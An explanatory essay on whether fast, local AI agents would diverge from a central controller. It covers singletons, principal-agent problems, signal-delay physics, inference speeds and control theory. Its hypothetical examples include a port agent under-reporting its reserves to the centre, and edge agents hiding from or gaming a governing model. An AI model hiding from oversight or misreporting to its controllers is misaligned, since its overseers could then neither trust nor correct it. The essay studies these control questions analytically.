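# Would many fast, local AI agents diverge from a central policy, and what would a world of many AIs be like?

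## What is the argument that local AI agents must diverge from a central controller?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about who would hold power in a world with machines far more capable than humans. Some expect one AI system, or one government or company controlling such a system, to gain a lead that nobody can close and to decide how the future goes from then on. Others expect many AI systems and human institutions to hold comparable power, with none in charge of the rest. The disagreement matters for AI safety because if one system controls everything, nearly everything depends on that system's goals. If power is spread among many, much also depends on how they treat one another and the humans among them.

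Some critics argue that no single AI could rule the world for long. It would have to act through agents all over the planet, and perhaps beyond it, and those agents would often have to act before instructions from the centre could reach them. The critics conclude that the agents would sooner or later stop serving the centre.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The usual word for a world with one winner is *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton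 if independent space colonies were within reach.

An AI that rules the world is only one way to meet this definition. Bostrom also counts a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a human mind that moves onto a computer, becomes superintelligent and dominates the world. A singleton might even lack a government. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. A moral code that requires its followers to favour one another could also become a singleton. Once enough agents have joined and can check on one another well enough, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. It is then a singleton if it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide.

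Bostrom allows that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background conditions, such as public security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no country dares to quit by itself.

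A singleton ends when its agents, alone or together, can threaten its supremacy and the centre cannot stop them. Because of this breadth, any argument against singletons must show that this would happen. A local agent that disobeys or has private aims does not by itself bring a singleton down, any more than a tax dodger brings down a state.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international bodies, and to technologies that might help a central power, such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI. He notes that wider use of cryptography could work the other way. He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, because security technologies could let it prevent internal challenges.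 People who argue that local agents must diverge from a central controller can accept that one AI might gain control of the world, and dispute only this last claim, that it could keep control.

The alternative is a *multipolar world*, in which multiple agents hold comparable power and none rules the rest. Today's system of rival great powers is an example. In a future one, some or nearly all of the powers might be AI systems.

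### The principal-agent problem

The difficulty that a ruling AI would have with its agents closely resembles what economists call the *principal-agent problem*. When someone (the principal) hires a lawyer, a builder or a chief executive to act for them, that agent knows more about the situation than the principal does and may use the knowledge for other ends. For example, the owner of a distant mine cannot easily tell whether a poor year came from thin ore or a lazy manager. Economists measure the principal's loss by *agency rents*, which are roughly the extra benefit that an agent can get from knowing more.

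*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay Tom Davidson co-wrote, describes how this problem resembles AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In both cases, the aim is to get agents to try to do what the principal wants.

In most writing on AI, the principal is a human and the agent is a machine, but here both are machines. A superintelligent AI that builds other AIs to act for it must ensure that they will not harm its interests, which Bostrom calls the *control problem* when humans face it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) applies economic theory to this problem and concludes that, under a wide set of circumstances, a superintelligent AI would voluntarily hold back its own superintelligent capabilities. An AI that expected trouble from powerful subordinates would have one reason to do this, but it would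 also give up the reach they would provide.

### Three senses of divergence

"Diverge" can mean three things, and the argument from local agents works only if one of them leads to the next. Suppose that a central AI runs the world's food supply, with the goal of keeping every city fed at the lowest cost, and that one of its local agents manages a port. (A *local agent* is an AI that senses, decides and acts in one place without waiting for the centre. The *central policy* is whatever goals and rules the centre wants all such agents to follow.)

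*Divergence in action* occurs when the local agent and the centre pursue the same goal but know different things, so the agent does something the centre would not have ordered. For example, a storm closes the harbour mouth, and the port agent sends a grain ship elsewhere. The centre, which has not yet heard of the storm, would have told the ship to come in.

*Drift* occurs when learning or long operation changes the agent's behaviour without anyone choosing this. After some years of the same winds and customers, for example, the port agent may keep back more grain in winter and give less weight to the centre's forecasts than its original version did. These habits may well be improvements.

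*Divergence in goals* occurs when the local agent acquires a goal that conflicts with the centre's. The port agent now treats large reserves of its own as an end in themselves, and it under-reports them so that the centre will not send them to a hungry city elsewhere.

An observer who saw only a ship turning away from the harbour could not tell which of the three caused it.

### The argument in six steps

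With these terms in hand, the argument from local agents runs as follows.

1. Signals take time. The centre learns of distant events late, and its orders arrive later still.
2. Effective action in distant or fast-changing places therefore needs local agents with discretion, that is, with authority to decide for themselves.
3. Discretion requires local learning and memory.
4. Learning changes an agent's behaviour and, eventually, its goals.
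5. The centre cannot detect and correct these changes as fast as they arise.
6. So local agents come to work against the centre, and no singleton is stable.

The argument starts from the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a central controller's information about a distant place is always somewhat old. A human would hardly notice the delay over distances on Earth, but a fraction of a second could be a long wait for a mind that thinks many thousands of times faster.

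Delays in communication are a reason to give local agents discretion. A port agent that had to ask before diverting each ship would lose ships. Armies face the same trade-off: units with some authority to decide in the field generally fight better than those that must wait for orders. A central AI could still tightly restrict its agents' design, but this would probably make them worse at their jobs. The loss would matter most when the central AI had rivals whose agents were not restricted in this way, as it would while competing to become a singleton.

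An agent that could not learn illustrates why discretion would require learning. Its designers would put its instructions in memory that nothing can rewrite, wipe the rest of its memory at regular intervals, and make it destroy itself if the backup copies of its instructions ever differed. Its goals would be safe from change, but it would be helpless before anything its designers had failed to foresee, which would be common at the edge of a large domain. Proponents of the argument conclude that an agent kept loyal in this way loses nearly all its ability to adapt. A singleton might accept that loss if it thought losing control would be worse, and techniques for copying goals without error might reduce the loss. The argument depends on the assumption that an agent useful enough to send out is also able to change.

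The fourth premise contains two claims, and the word "eventually" obscures the step from one to the other. The first is that learning changes behaviour, which is true almost by definition, since an agent that acted exactly as before in every situation would have learned nothing of use. The further claim that learning changes goals is about how deep the changes go. A doctor who moves to a new country learns new drugs, diseases and rules, but she may still want exactly what she wanted before, to make her patients well.

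The claim about correction depends on whether the centre can correct agents faster than they change. The centre has to notice that an agent has changed, work out whether the change does harm, and send a remedy. Each stage takes time, and the agent keeps learning meanwhile. The delay in the first premise is therefore both the reason for sending out independent agents and one reason the centre struggles to correct them.

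The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the agents who turn against the centre will also become strong enough, alone or together, to escape its power. Bostrom's definition allows any amount of disobedience short of that.

### Small units and slow governors

Two observations about the likely structure of large AI systems give support to parts of this argument without reaching its conclusion.

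One argument comes from Phil Goetz's *Exploitation and cooperation in ecology, government, business, and AI* (2010), which begins with a study of ecological networks. The study compared networks in which species eat one another with networks in which they help one another, as flowers and pollinators do. Predator-prey networks last better when they consist of small, tight clusters with few outside links, while networks of mutual help last better when species share many partners. Goetz asked what this might mean for governments, companies and AI. He argued that any AI will have internal structure, and that most of its computation will take place in small, local units.

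He briefly gave three reasons. First, power-law distributions are everywhere, and in many of them the numerous small members together outweigh the few large ones. Second, efficient transport and communication networks tend to be fractal, with large channels that branch into ever smaller ones, as blood vessels do. Third, the speed of light favours computation close to its inputs.

Goetz was concerned about the welfare of these units, not that they would rebel. He reasoned that if most of an AI's computation happens in small units, so does most of its potential consciousness, and its designers ought to consider the welfare of its parts. He suspected that a strict hierarchy would lend itself to exploiting them, and that a looser design, in which software agents bid for tasks as in a market, would better suit relationships of mutual benefit. He acknowledged limits in applying the ecological study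 to AI. It showed that exploitation produces clustered networks, not that clustered networks produce exploitation, and the components of an AI might not be free to leave a bad partner. Goetz therefore gives a reason to expect many small centres of thought, but no reason to expect them to want different things.

The other observation is that at least one of the models governing a system will run more slowly than the fast models acting in real time at its edge, perhaps by a factor of ten or much more. That governing model must follow slow trends across the entire system, so it has to read an enormous amount of data. The layers below can summarise the data only to a degree, because simple summaries lose deeper patterns, which may include signs that agents at the edge are hiding from the governing model or gaming its rules.

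This slowness is separate from signal delay and would remain even if every model sat in the same building. It is relevant to the claim that the centre cannot correct its agents in time, but it is far from proving it, since a slow centre may be adequate for problems that develop slowly. It is unclear whether the slowness has any consequences for safety.

### Factions without distance

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in its article *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no singleton can last. His argument does not depend on signal delay. He claims that minds and political orders are never fully unified. They hold together while they pursue a narrow aim against outside resistance, and fall back into incoherence when the resistance goes away.

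One of Tivy's arguments is that any value depends on ideas about what the world contains, and an agent that succeeds in changing the world may leave those ideas without a clear meaning. His example is American liberty. He writes that however clear the concept was in the eighteenth century, its own success has made it ambiguous, futile or even harmful. Humans deal with this by letting their values shift. An AI that is supposed to guard one fixed set of values forever cannot do that, and the faster it transforms the world, the sooner it will face this problem.

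Tivy also argues that a large agency would develop factions, because it has to divide its work and test rival strategies that it cannot compare in theory. He imagines a superintelligence unsure whether to rely on something like heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. It can find out only by building both. The two then compete for space and resources, and each has a stake in its own survival. Specialised branches such as armies, intelligence services, industries and powerful cities raise the same difficulty, because they have politics of their own. "Even if they all agree on ultimate values", Tivy writes, their practical incentives are irreconcilable. A superintelligent dictator trying to manage this would either lose touch as the system adapted to evade him, or internalise so much of the conflict that he could no longer stay coherent.

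Tivy concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" because a singleton, by definition, has no enemies. Enemies help ordinary states control their factions, and without them he expects every faction to seek independence from the others.

One objection is that AIs could escape this through better diplomacy than humans can manage. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky led into the mathematics of stable agents, hoped to find designs with provable guarantees. For example, two AIs that could read each other's source code might each prove that the other would cooperate. Tivy replies that such schemes run into the limits of self-reference, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which seem to prevent any consistent system of calculation from fully modelling its own consequences. He is more cautious here than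 elsewhere, calling these results suggestive, and he also cites the institute's failure to find such designs.

If Tivy is right, faster communication would not stop an AI on a single planet, or even in a single data centre, from breaking up much as an interstellar one would.

### Machinery that no controller can contain

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry defend an even broader claim. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a field of research into the theoretical limits on controlling any artificial general intelligence (AGI) by any method of causation. The field aims to find processes that no controller could stop, and to use them to prove that an AGI cannot stay safe in the long term.

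The central theory of this school is called substrate needs convergence, after the material, or substrate, from which the machines are made. *Substrate Needs Convergence* argues that AGI will gradually change under strong evolutionary pressure to expand itself, and that over the long term this will make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory applies to AI systems comprehensive enough to form a machine ecosystem that can maintain and reproduce its own parts without human help. Its defenders hold that preventing this outcome is impossible in principle once such systems exist, and that the only safe course is never to build them.

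According to the argument, a controller must sense what is going on, model it, predict the effects, compare them with its goals and then correct them. But the parts of a large machine affect their surroundings in countless physical ways, and the controller can sense and adjust only a tiny share of these effects. More monitoring is of limited help, because tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces of code, each with side effects of its own. Some of the effects that escape control will happen to help the components that cause them survive or multiply, so those components and their effects become more common. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so a world that suits the machines may become less and less suitable for humans.

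No component in this argument needs to *want* anything. A component that spreads because of an accidental effect on its surroundings has no more of a goal than a weed does. For the same reason, Ellen and Landry do not think that giving an AGI good goals would solve the problem. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory that Ellen helped to edit, takes its title from this point. Its author declines to say whether the theory is true, but reports becoming less sceptical after studying it more closely.

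The theory also treats a singleton and a multipolar world much alike. Both would consist of machinery that learns, reproduces and changes, and Ellen doubts that we can distinguish one artificial agent from many at all when parts can be copied and swapped so freely. Even if the argument from local agents is right, the theory gives no reason to think that a world of many AIs would be safer.

### From different actions to different goals

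Tivy attributes conflict to politics, and Ellen and Landry attribute it to selection. Signal delay alone explains only why agents act differently, so an argument that starts from delay must still show why their goals would diverge. Two agents with the same goal may behave differently because they have different information, but this gives neither a reason to adopt another goal. Once news of the storm reaches the centre, it will agree with the port agent that the ship should have gone elsewhere. The agent served its purpose by departing from its orders instead of waiting.

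Something else has to turn this difference into opposition, and learning is one of a few things that might. The port agent cannot see from the harbour whether distant cities have enough to eat, so it needs targets it can observe locally, such as full warehouses or fast unloading. If its training rewards it for meeting those targets, it may come to pursue them for their own sake, even when they get in the way of feeding people.

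Selection could also make local agents diverge from the central controller, even if no individual agent changes. If agents can copy themselves, and those that guard their own resources leave more copies, then such agents will spread through the system, however faithful the first generation was. This requires that the copies vary and that the controller fails to remove the self-seeking ones.

Tivy's factions also suggest that agents might keep a common final goal and still fight, because each needs the same energy, steel or territory to carry out its own plan for reaching it. The port agent and its counterpart at a rival port could both sincerely want to feed cities, while each is sure that the grain is safer in its own stores. Their quarrel over means could still do the centre a great deal of damage.

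Evolution made people look after themselves and their kin, so every manager or general comes to the job with interests that the employer did not choose and that can cause conflict. An AI that designs its own agents could leave such interests out, and those who think a singleton could last rely heavily on this difference. Those who think it could not last reply that self-interest can arise without being designed in. The cells of a body share a common origin and depend on one another for survival, yet some of them still turn cancerous.

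## Why would fast AI minds be small and local?

The argument from local agents starts with signal delays, which hold a mind back more the faster it thinks. A fast mind must be compact because its parts have to exchange signals to work together. It must also be close to whatever it deals with, or it will spend most of its time waiting for information and replies. A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a data centre packed with fast chips is compact, but it may serve customers on every continent.

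### How size limits speed

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. If a computer completes a step every nanosecond, parts more than about 30 centimetres apart cannot affect each other within one step. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), Anders Sandberg concludes that very fast computation must be "very small and localized".

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated what the laws of physics would allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre to do. If all its mass were converted into energy for computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Lloyd also calculated that each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal takes to cross the computer.

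A computer has to work in parallel if its parts flip bits much faster than a signal can cross it. Dividing the same energy among more parts doesn't increase the total number of operations per second, because each part runs more slowly. To do more of its work in sequence, with each step depending on the last, the computer has to be smaller. In Lloyd's calculation, a signal can cross the computer in about the time of one bit flip only when the computer is as dense as a black hole.

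Some problems can be solved quickly in parallel. For example, many processors can add up a long list of numbers by summing pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on. Other problems, such as predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, are hard to split up this way because each step needs the result of the one before. A very large mind could therefore be fast at the first kind of problem but slow whenever its distant parts had to agree.

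A signal takes very roughly ten milliseconds to cross the human brain, and in that time light in an optical fibre covers about 2,000 km. An electronic mind that thought at human speed could be that wide and still be as unified as a person. At a *speed-up* of 1,000, meaning it thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, the limit would be 2 km. At a speed-up of 1,000,000, it would be 2 metres.

This constraint will probably tighten as engineering improves, because faster processors will make messages seem slower to the minds that run on them. Sandberg estimates that computer switches could become about 100,000 times faster before the energy involved began to break the material's chemical bonds. Signals can hardly get any faster, because radio waves already travel at nearly the speed of light and signals in fibre at about 70% of it.

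### How long a delay feels

If a mind with speed-up *S* sends a signal over a distance *d* at speed *v*, the wait for a reply feels like *S* × 2*d*/*v*. Light in fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away, so a round trip takes 0.2 seconds. That feels like 200 seconds at a speed-up of 1,000, and like 2.3 days at 1,000,000. A mind at speed-up 1,000 that wants replies within one felt second must stay within about 100 km of whoever it is talking to.

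| Distance | Round trip | Felt at speed-up 1,000 | Felt at speed-up 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Far side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 1 month |
| Mars at its nearest | 6 minutes | 4 days | 12 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 1 month | 85 years |

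Better cables would not change much on Earth. Even a signal that went straight through the planet at the full speed of light would take 0.085 seconds to reach the far side and return.

A delay that feels long isn't always harmful. A cargo ship moves about two metres in 0.2 seconds. If a port's AI thought a million times faster than a person, waiting that long for the centre's advice about an incoming ship would feel like more than two days, but the advice would still arrive in plenty of time. Delay makes local decisions necessary only if something important changes before the answer comes. Over distances on Earth, the things that change that quickly are mostly other machines, such as an attacker's software or a rival's trading program. Sandberg describes how delays in automated share trading fell from seconds around 2000 to less than ten milliseconds by 2010, which would make a trading program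 on another continent too slow to compete. He cites a claim that an advantage of one millisecond was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Communication delays with Mars are long even by human standards. A vehicle there that starts to slide into a crater cannot wait six minutes for instructions, no matter how fast or slow the minds at either end are.

Sandberg also doubts that extreme speed is useful everywhere. A sensor that takes readings more often collects less light or sound for each one, until random noise hides the signal. A mind that decides sooner has less information to use. He expects speed to benefit small systems in places with strong, fast-changing signals more than large systems that must interpret weak and uncertain ones.

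### Hanson's cities of fast minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society living under these limits. Its members are brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. Ems can run at different speeds, and Hanson expects an em's hardware cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed.

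Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained his reasoning. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory to store her brain. Computing power is the main expense unless an em runs so slowly that memory costs more, and slowing down further then saves little. Where cost is proportional to speed, an hour of felt time costs about the same for a fast em as for a slow one, so ems have little financial reason to stay slow.

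Hanson thinks ems would typically run 1,000 times faster than humans. A body about a millimetre tall would suit an em at that speed, because many physical systems respond more slowly as they get larger. A human-sized body would seem unbearably sluggish to such a fast mind. In a tiny body, gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger.

Most ems would meet in virtual reality, which works well if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. For ems at speed-up 1,000, Hanson calculates a limit of 15 km. Although this assumes signals travel at light speed, it is stricter than the 100 km above because it allows only a tenth of a felt second for a reply. Ems would therefore crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes would take up about half the volume. Transport across a city would feel so slow that ems would make most goods nearby, and they would have little interest in space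 travel. Managers would be among the faster ems.

This society only partly supports the argument from local agents. Distance matters a great deal, but most of the population lives close together, so a ruler in the largest city could reach most subjects with little delay and would need independent agents mainly in other cities and remote places. Hanson's distances also reflect human habits of conversation, which ems inherit from the people they copy. An AI with a different design might send a question, work on something else for what feels like two days, and then read the answer, as people once did with letters.

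### Large models in distant data centres

Today's AI models are fast by human standards, but far slower than Hanson's ems. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, an announcement from the chip company Cerebras, Joyce Er (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. She says this is 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 writes about 70 tokens per second. People speak two or three words a second, so these models write roughly 20 to 200 times faster than a person talks.

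At 70 tokens per second, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes about 71 seconds. If the user is on the far side of the Earth, signalling adds about 0.3% to the wait. At 750 tokens per second, it adds 3%, and if models became ten times faster again, it would add 30%. The delay would become noticeable at much lower speeds for an agent that had to consult a distant computer after every short step.

The strongest models are also too large to run just anywhere. The research group Epoch AI lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 45 Nvidia H100 chips, a common data-centre processor.

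Delays between these chips already limit how fast a large model can run. Ege Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled what happens when a company splits a model across *n* chips. In a simplified version, the time per token is

*A*(√*n* − 1) + *B*/*n*.

*B* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model from its memory, and *A* reflects the delay each time the chips combine their results. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the communication, so beyond some number it makes the model slower. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, Erdil's fuller model gives a top speed of 122 tokens per second, reached with 48 H100 chips. A more economical arrangement uses eight chips and runs at half that speed. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of theoretical limits, puts the ceiling for a model of this size at about 750 tokens per second on newer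 memory.

This is far from Hanson's assumption that anyone can buy a thousandfold speed-up at a proportional price, although he had different hardware in mind. It also shows that larger minds are already slower. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger runs about ten times slower.

Most of the delay between chips comes from electronics and software, which engineers can improve, rather than from the speed of light. In Erdil's model, just starting an exchange between chips takes about seven microseconds. Light travels two kilometres in that time, while the chips may sit in the same cabinet. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends faster connections, and more memory per chip so that a model fits on fewer chips. These changes would connect a model's hardware more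 tightly without moving it closer to its users.

Distance matters more for small models on the fastest chips. Casey Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports that one service starts answering in less than ten milliseconds and runs a 31-billion-parameter model at up to 3,431 tokens per second. Anyone more than about 1,000 km away would wait longer for the signals to travel than for the model to start answering.

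### Small models on phones and single chips

Models that run on a user's own device have improved quickly. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that run on one gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched the strongest models of 6 to 12 months earlier. They warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Size explains only part of this lag. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that even the best open models of any size, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

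Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that would fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on a composite index of benchmarks rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. This was possible partly because newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and partly because developers store the parameters less precisely. Storing them less precisely slightly reduces accuracy, and the scores come from the full-precision versions, so they somewhat overstate the laptop's performance.

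Phones are further behind. In *Pocket Power* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that the abilities of the best models take about 23 months to reach a phone, though he relied on a single coding benchmark. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that the company compressed from 54 gigabytes to 3.9, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro.

Moving a model closer to the user often makes it slower. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a medical model with 27 billion parameters on two ordinary computers without using their graphics chips. The faster one produced 2.4 tokens per second. The slower one took 85 seconds to produce its first token, long enough for a signal to travel to the far side of the Earth and back more than 400 times. Much of the difference between devices and data centres comes from electrical power. According to Artificial Analysis'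 *Consumer Inference Systems*, phones run on 2 to 20 watts and data-centre systems on 700 watts to 600 kilowatts.

Cost and privacy are other reasons to run AI locally. Desert Ant Labs' *On-device intelligence for every product* (2026) advertises small, specialised models that answer in milliseconds and save app makers the cost of renting a larger one. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 4 can run on a phone in airplane mode, so no data has to leave the device.

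Robots and vehicles have the clearest need for speed. Sandberg notes that a car's airbag controller must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Erdil puts a typical signal to a server and back at about 100 milliseconds, so the controller has to be local. But it does not have to learn, and it has no goals that could diverge from anyone's. Simple electronics could already make its decision in the early 1970s. Driving requires far more intelligence but allows seconds for many decisions, so a designer can put fast reflexes in the machine and leave much of the planning to a larger model elsewhere, as long as the connection holds.

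## Can a slow centre control fast agents?

Even if every local agent always has exactly the same goals as the centre, delay could still do harm. If the centre's corrections reach the port too late, ships will queue and grain will rot. The amount of harm depends on what happens at the port while the messages travel. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system close to a target, describes this relationship fairly exactly.

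### When delay is ruinous

Suppose a controller tries to hold a single error at zero, such as the difference between the actual and the planned number of ships waiting outside the port. At each time step, conditions at the port multiply the existing error by some number *a*, and a random shock with a variance (average squared size) of 1 is added. An existing error grows if *a* is more than 1, as when waiting ships block the channel and hold up others, and dies away if *a* is less than 1, as when a short queue clears by itself.

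The controller's response to a shock takes effect *d* steps later. Suppose the controller is otherwise perfect, so that it knows *a* exactly and remembers every order it has given. It can cancel what is left of every shock at least *d* steps old, but it can do nothing about newer ones, each of which has grown or shrunk by a factor of *a* for every step since it struck. Adding up their variances gives the variance of the error:

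1 + *a*^2 + *a*^4 + … + *a*^(2*d* − 2) = (*a*^(2*d*) − 1)/(*a*^2 − 1).

If *a* is exactly 1, the sum is simply *d*.

| Delay in steps | Error variance, *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 50 | 65,600 |

When *a* is 1.1, an error grows by only 10% per step, but a delay of 50 steps makes the typical error about 256 times as large as a typical shock. When *a* is 0.9, the variance never exceeds 5.3, its value with no controller, so the port hardly needs a controller and a very late one achieves almost nothing.

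Whether a slow centre can control fast agents therefore depends on how many times an error can double before the correction arrives. During the 0.2-second round trip to the far side of the Earth, rot that doubles every hour grows by about 0.004%, while a software attack that doubled every ten milliseconds would grow about a millionfold.

A crude local rule can remove much of the danger. A device at the port that removed a fifth of the error at every step, without knowing the cause, would reduce *a* from 1.1 to 0.88, and the variance would then stay below 4.5 however late the centre was. Like a thermostat, the device wouldn't have to learn anything. Some of the work that the centre is too slow to do therefore doesn't need the learning that discretion requires according to the argument from local agents.

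The example is very simple. A real port has many quantities that affect one another, so a rule that steadies one can unsettle another. Someone also has to work out beforehand which errors will grow.

### Fast reflexes and slow plans

Engineers call this arrangement *layered control*. Fast, crude loops at the bottom handle whatever cannot wait, and slower, more accurate loops above them handle the rest. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes how the combination can be both fast and accurate even though neither layer is both. Computers similarly pair a small, fast memory with a large, slow one.

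*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, by Nakahira, Liu, the control theorist John Doyle and colleagues, uses the eye as an example of layered control in the human body. A reflex in the brainstem turns the eyes to make up for head movements, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Following a moving object requires a loop through the visual cortex, which is more accurate but takes about 100 milliseconds. Anyone can notice the difference. If the head is still and a hand moves from side to side, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second, but if the hand is still and the head shakes, the blurring starts only at a much higher rate.

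The nerves suit these jobs. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few large fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many small ones, which together carry more information. The nerve that brings motion signals from the inner ear has about 20,000 fibres, while the optic nerve has about a million much thinner ones.

Nakahira and colleagues put a price on each shortcoming, for the case where *a* equals 1. If no shock is larger than 1, the worst error is at least

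max(0, *T* + 1) + 1/(2^*R* − 1).

Here *R* is the number of bits the loop carries per step, and *T* is its delay minus any advance warning. With enough warning, the first term falls to zero and only the amount of information matters. A mountain biker who sees a tree well ahead can use slow, detailed vision to plan a way round it. The biker can't see every bump coming, so spinal reflexes have to handle the bumps.

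A central AI would be well placed to handle anything that gives the same sort of warning as the tree. If forecasters can see a storm five days ahead, a delay of 0.2 seconds doesn't matter, and a centre that can read every weather station in the world has an advantage over a port agent that has data only from its own harbour. A governing model can do this even if it runs ten or more times slower than the models below it, as long as the trends it follows are slower still.

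The formula has modest experimental support. Four people steered along a trail on a screen while the experimenters delayed the wheel's signals, made them coarser, or did both. The errors from delay and coarseness roughly added up, as the model predicts. In robotics, *RRT\*-Guided Dual-Layer PPO Robust Control and Planning for Autonomous Bicycles* reports tests of self-driving bicycles on rough ground. On the higher of two sets of stairs, a one-layer controller succeeded in 17.6% of runs and a two-layer controller in 97.7%. The two-layer controller took one to two and a half seconds longer to finish.

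Delay still affects a system with layers of control, because even the lowest layer has a delay. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* describes a simulated fruit fly with three layers of control, which walks much like a real one and can recover from a push. It recovers less well once its delays exceed those of real flies, which suggests that real flies' delays are already close to the longest that allow good recovery.

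Prediction can partly make up for delay. Top table-tennis players complete a forehand stroke in under 200 milliseconds, although what they see takes about 160 milliseconds to affect the arm. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* explains how an animal could control such fast movements by using copies of its own motor commands to predict their results before sensory feedback arrives. A central AI could also run a model of each port and act on the forecast. But the perfect controller in the worked example already predicts everything it can, and its remaining errors all come from unpredictable shocks.

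### Decisions that have to agree

Fast local decisions work best when each place can solve its problems on its own. Suppose instead that AI agents at two ports on opposite sides of an ocean each promise the last grain ship to a different city. Both agents acted sensibly on what they knew, and both want every city fed, but one of the promises will fail.

Distributed databases, which keep copies of the same records in several places, face this problem too. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, that such a system must make a choice whenever the network between its copies fails. It can either keep every answer up to date (*consistency*), in which case some copies must refuse requests, or let every working copy keep answering (*availability*), in which case some answers may be wrong. Even when the network is working, keeping answers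 up to date takes time, because a copy that checks with a distant one before it answers must wait for at least a round trip.

The better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. In 2007, Amazon's engineers described a shopping cart that accepts new items even when some copies of the cart can't be reached, and merges the different versions later. Deleted items sometimes reappear, which is a minor annoyance in a shopping cart, but the same approach would be unacceptable for controlling missiles.

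Brewer illustrated a middle course with cash machines. A machine that loses touch with the bank can keep paying out up to a small limit per customer. Some people will overdraw, but the bank has decided in advance how much it can stand to lose. A central AI could likewise give each port a quota of grain that it may promise without asking. The ports would then never promise the same grain twice. But some grain would sit idle at one port while another ran short, and the centre would have to revise the quotas as conditions changed.

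The centre can limit how far agents diverge in action without knowing what each one is doing at every moment, if it sets a bound on what any of them can do before the next message arrives. Tightening that bound reduces the risk of large mistakes but stops agents from using some of their local knowledge.

### When headquarters should decide

Economists who study delegation usually drop the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions. Each division's decision should suit its local conditions but also fit with the other's. For example, a carmaker selling in two countries wants to suit the tastes of each, but saves money if the designs are similar. Only each division's manager knows its local conditions, and each cares more about their own division's profits than the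 other's. The company can either let the managers talk to each other and then decide for their own divisions, or have them report to a headquarters that decides for both.

Alonso and colleagues showed that if managers' interests are close enough, letting them decide can work better than having headquarters decide, however important coordination is. When coordination matters a lot, headquarters will impose a compromise and largely ignore local conditions. Each manager therefore exaggerates to pull the compromise their way, and headquarters learns less. Managers who decide for themselves know that a clash would hurt them both, so they listen to each other more and exaggerate less.

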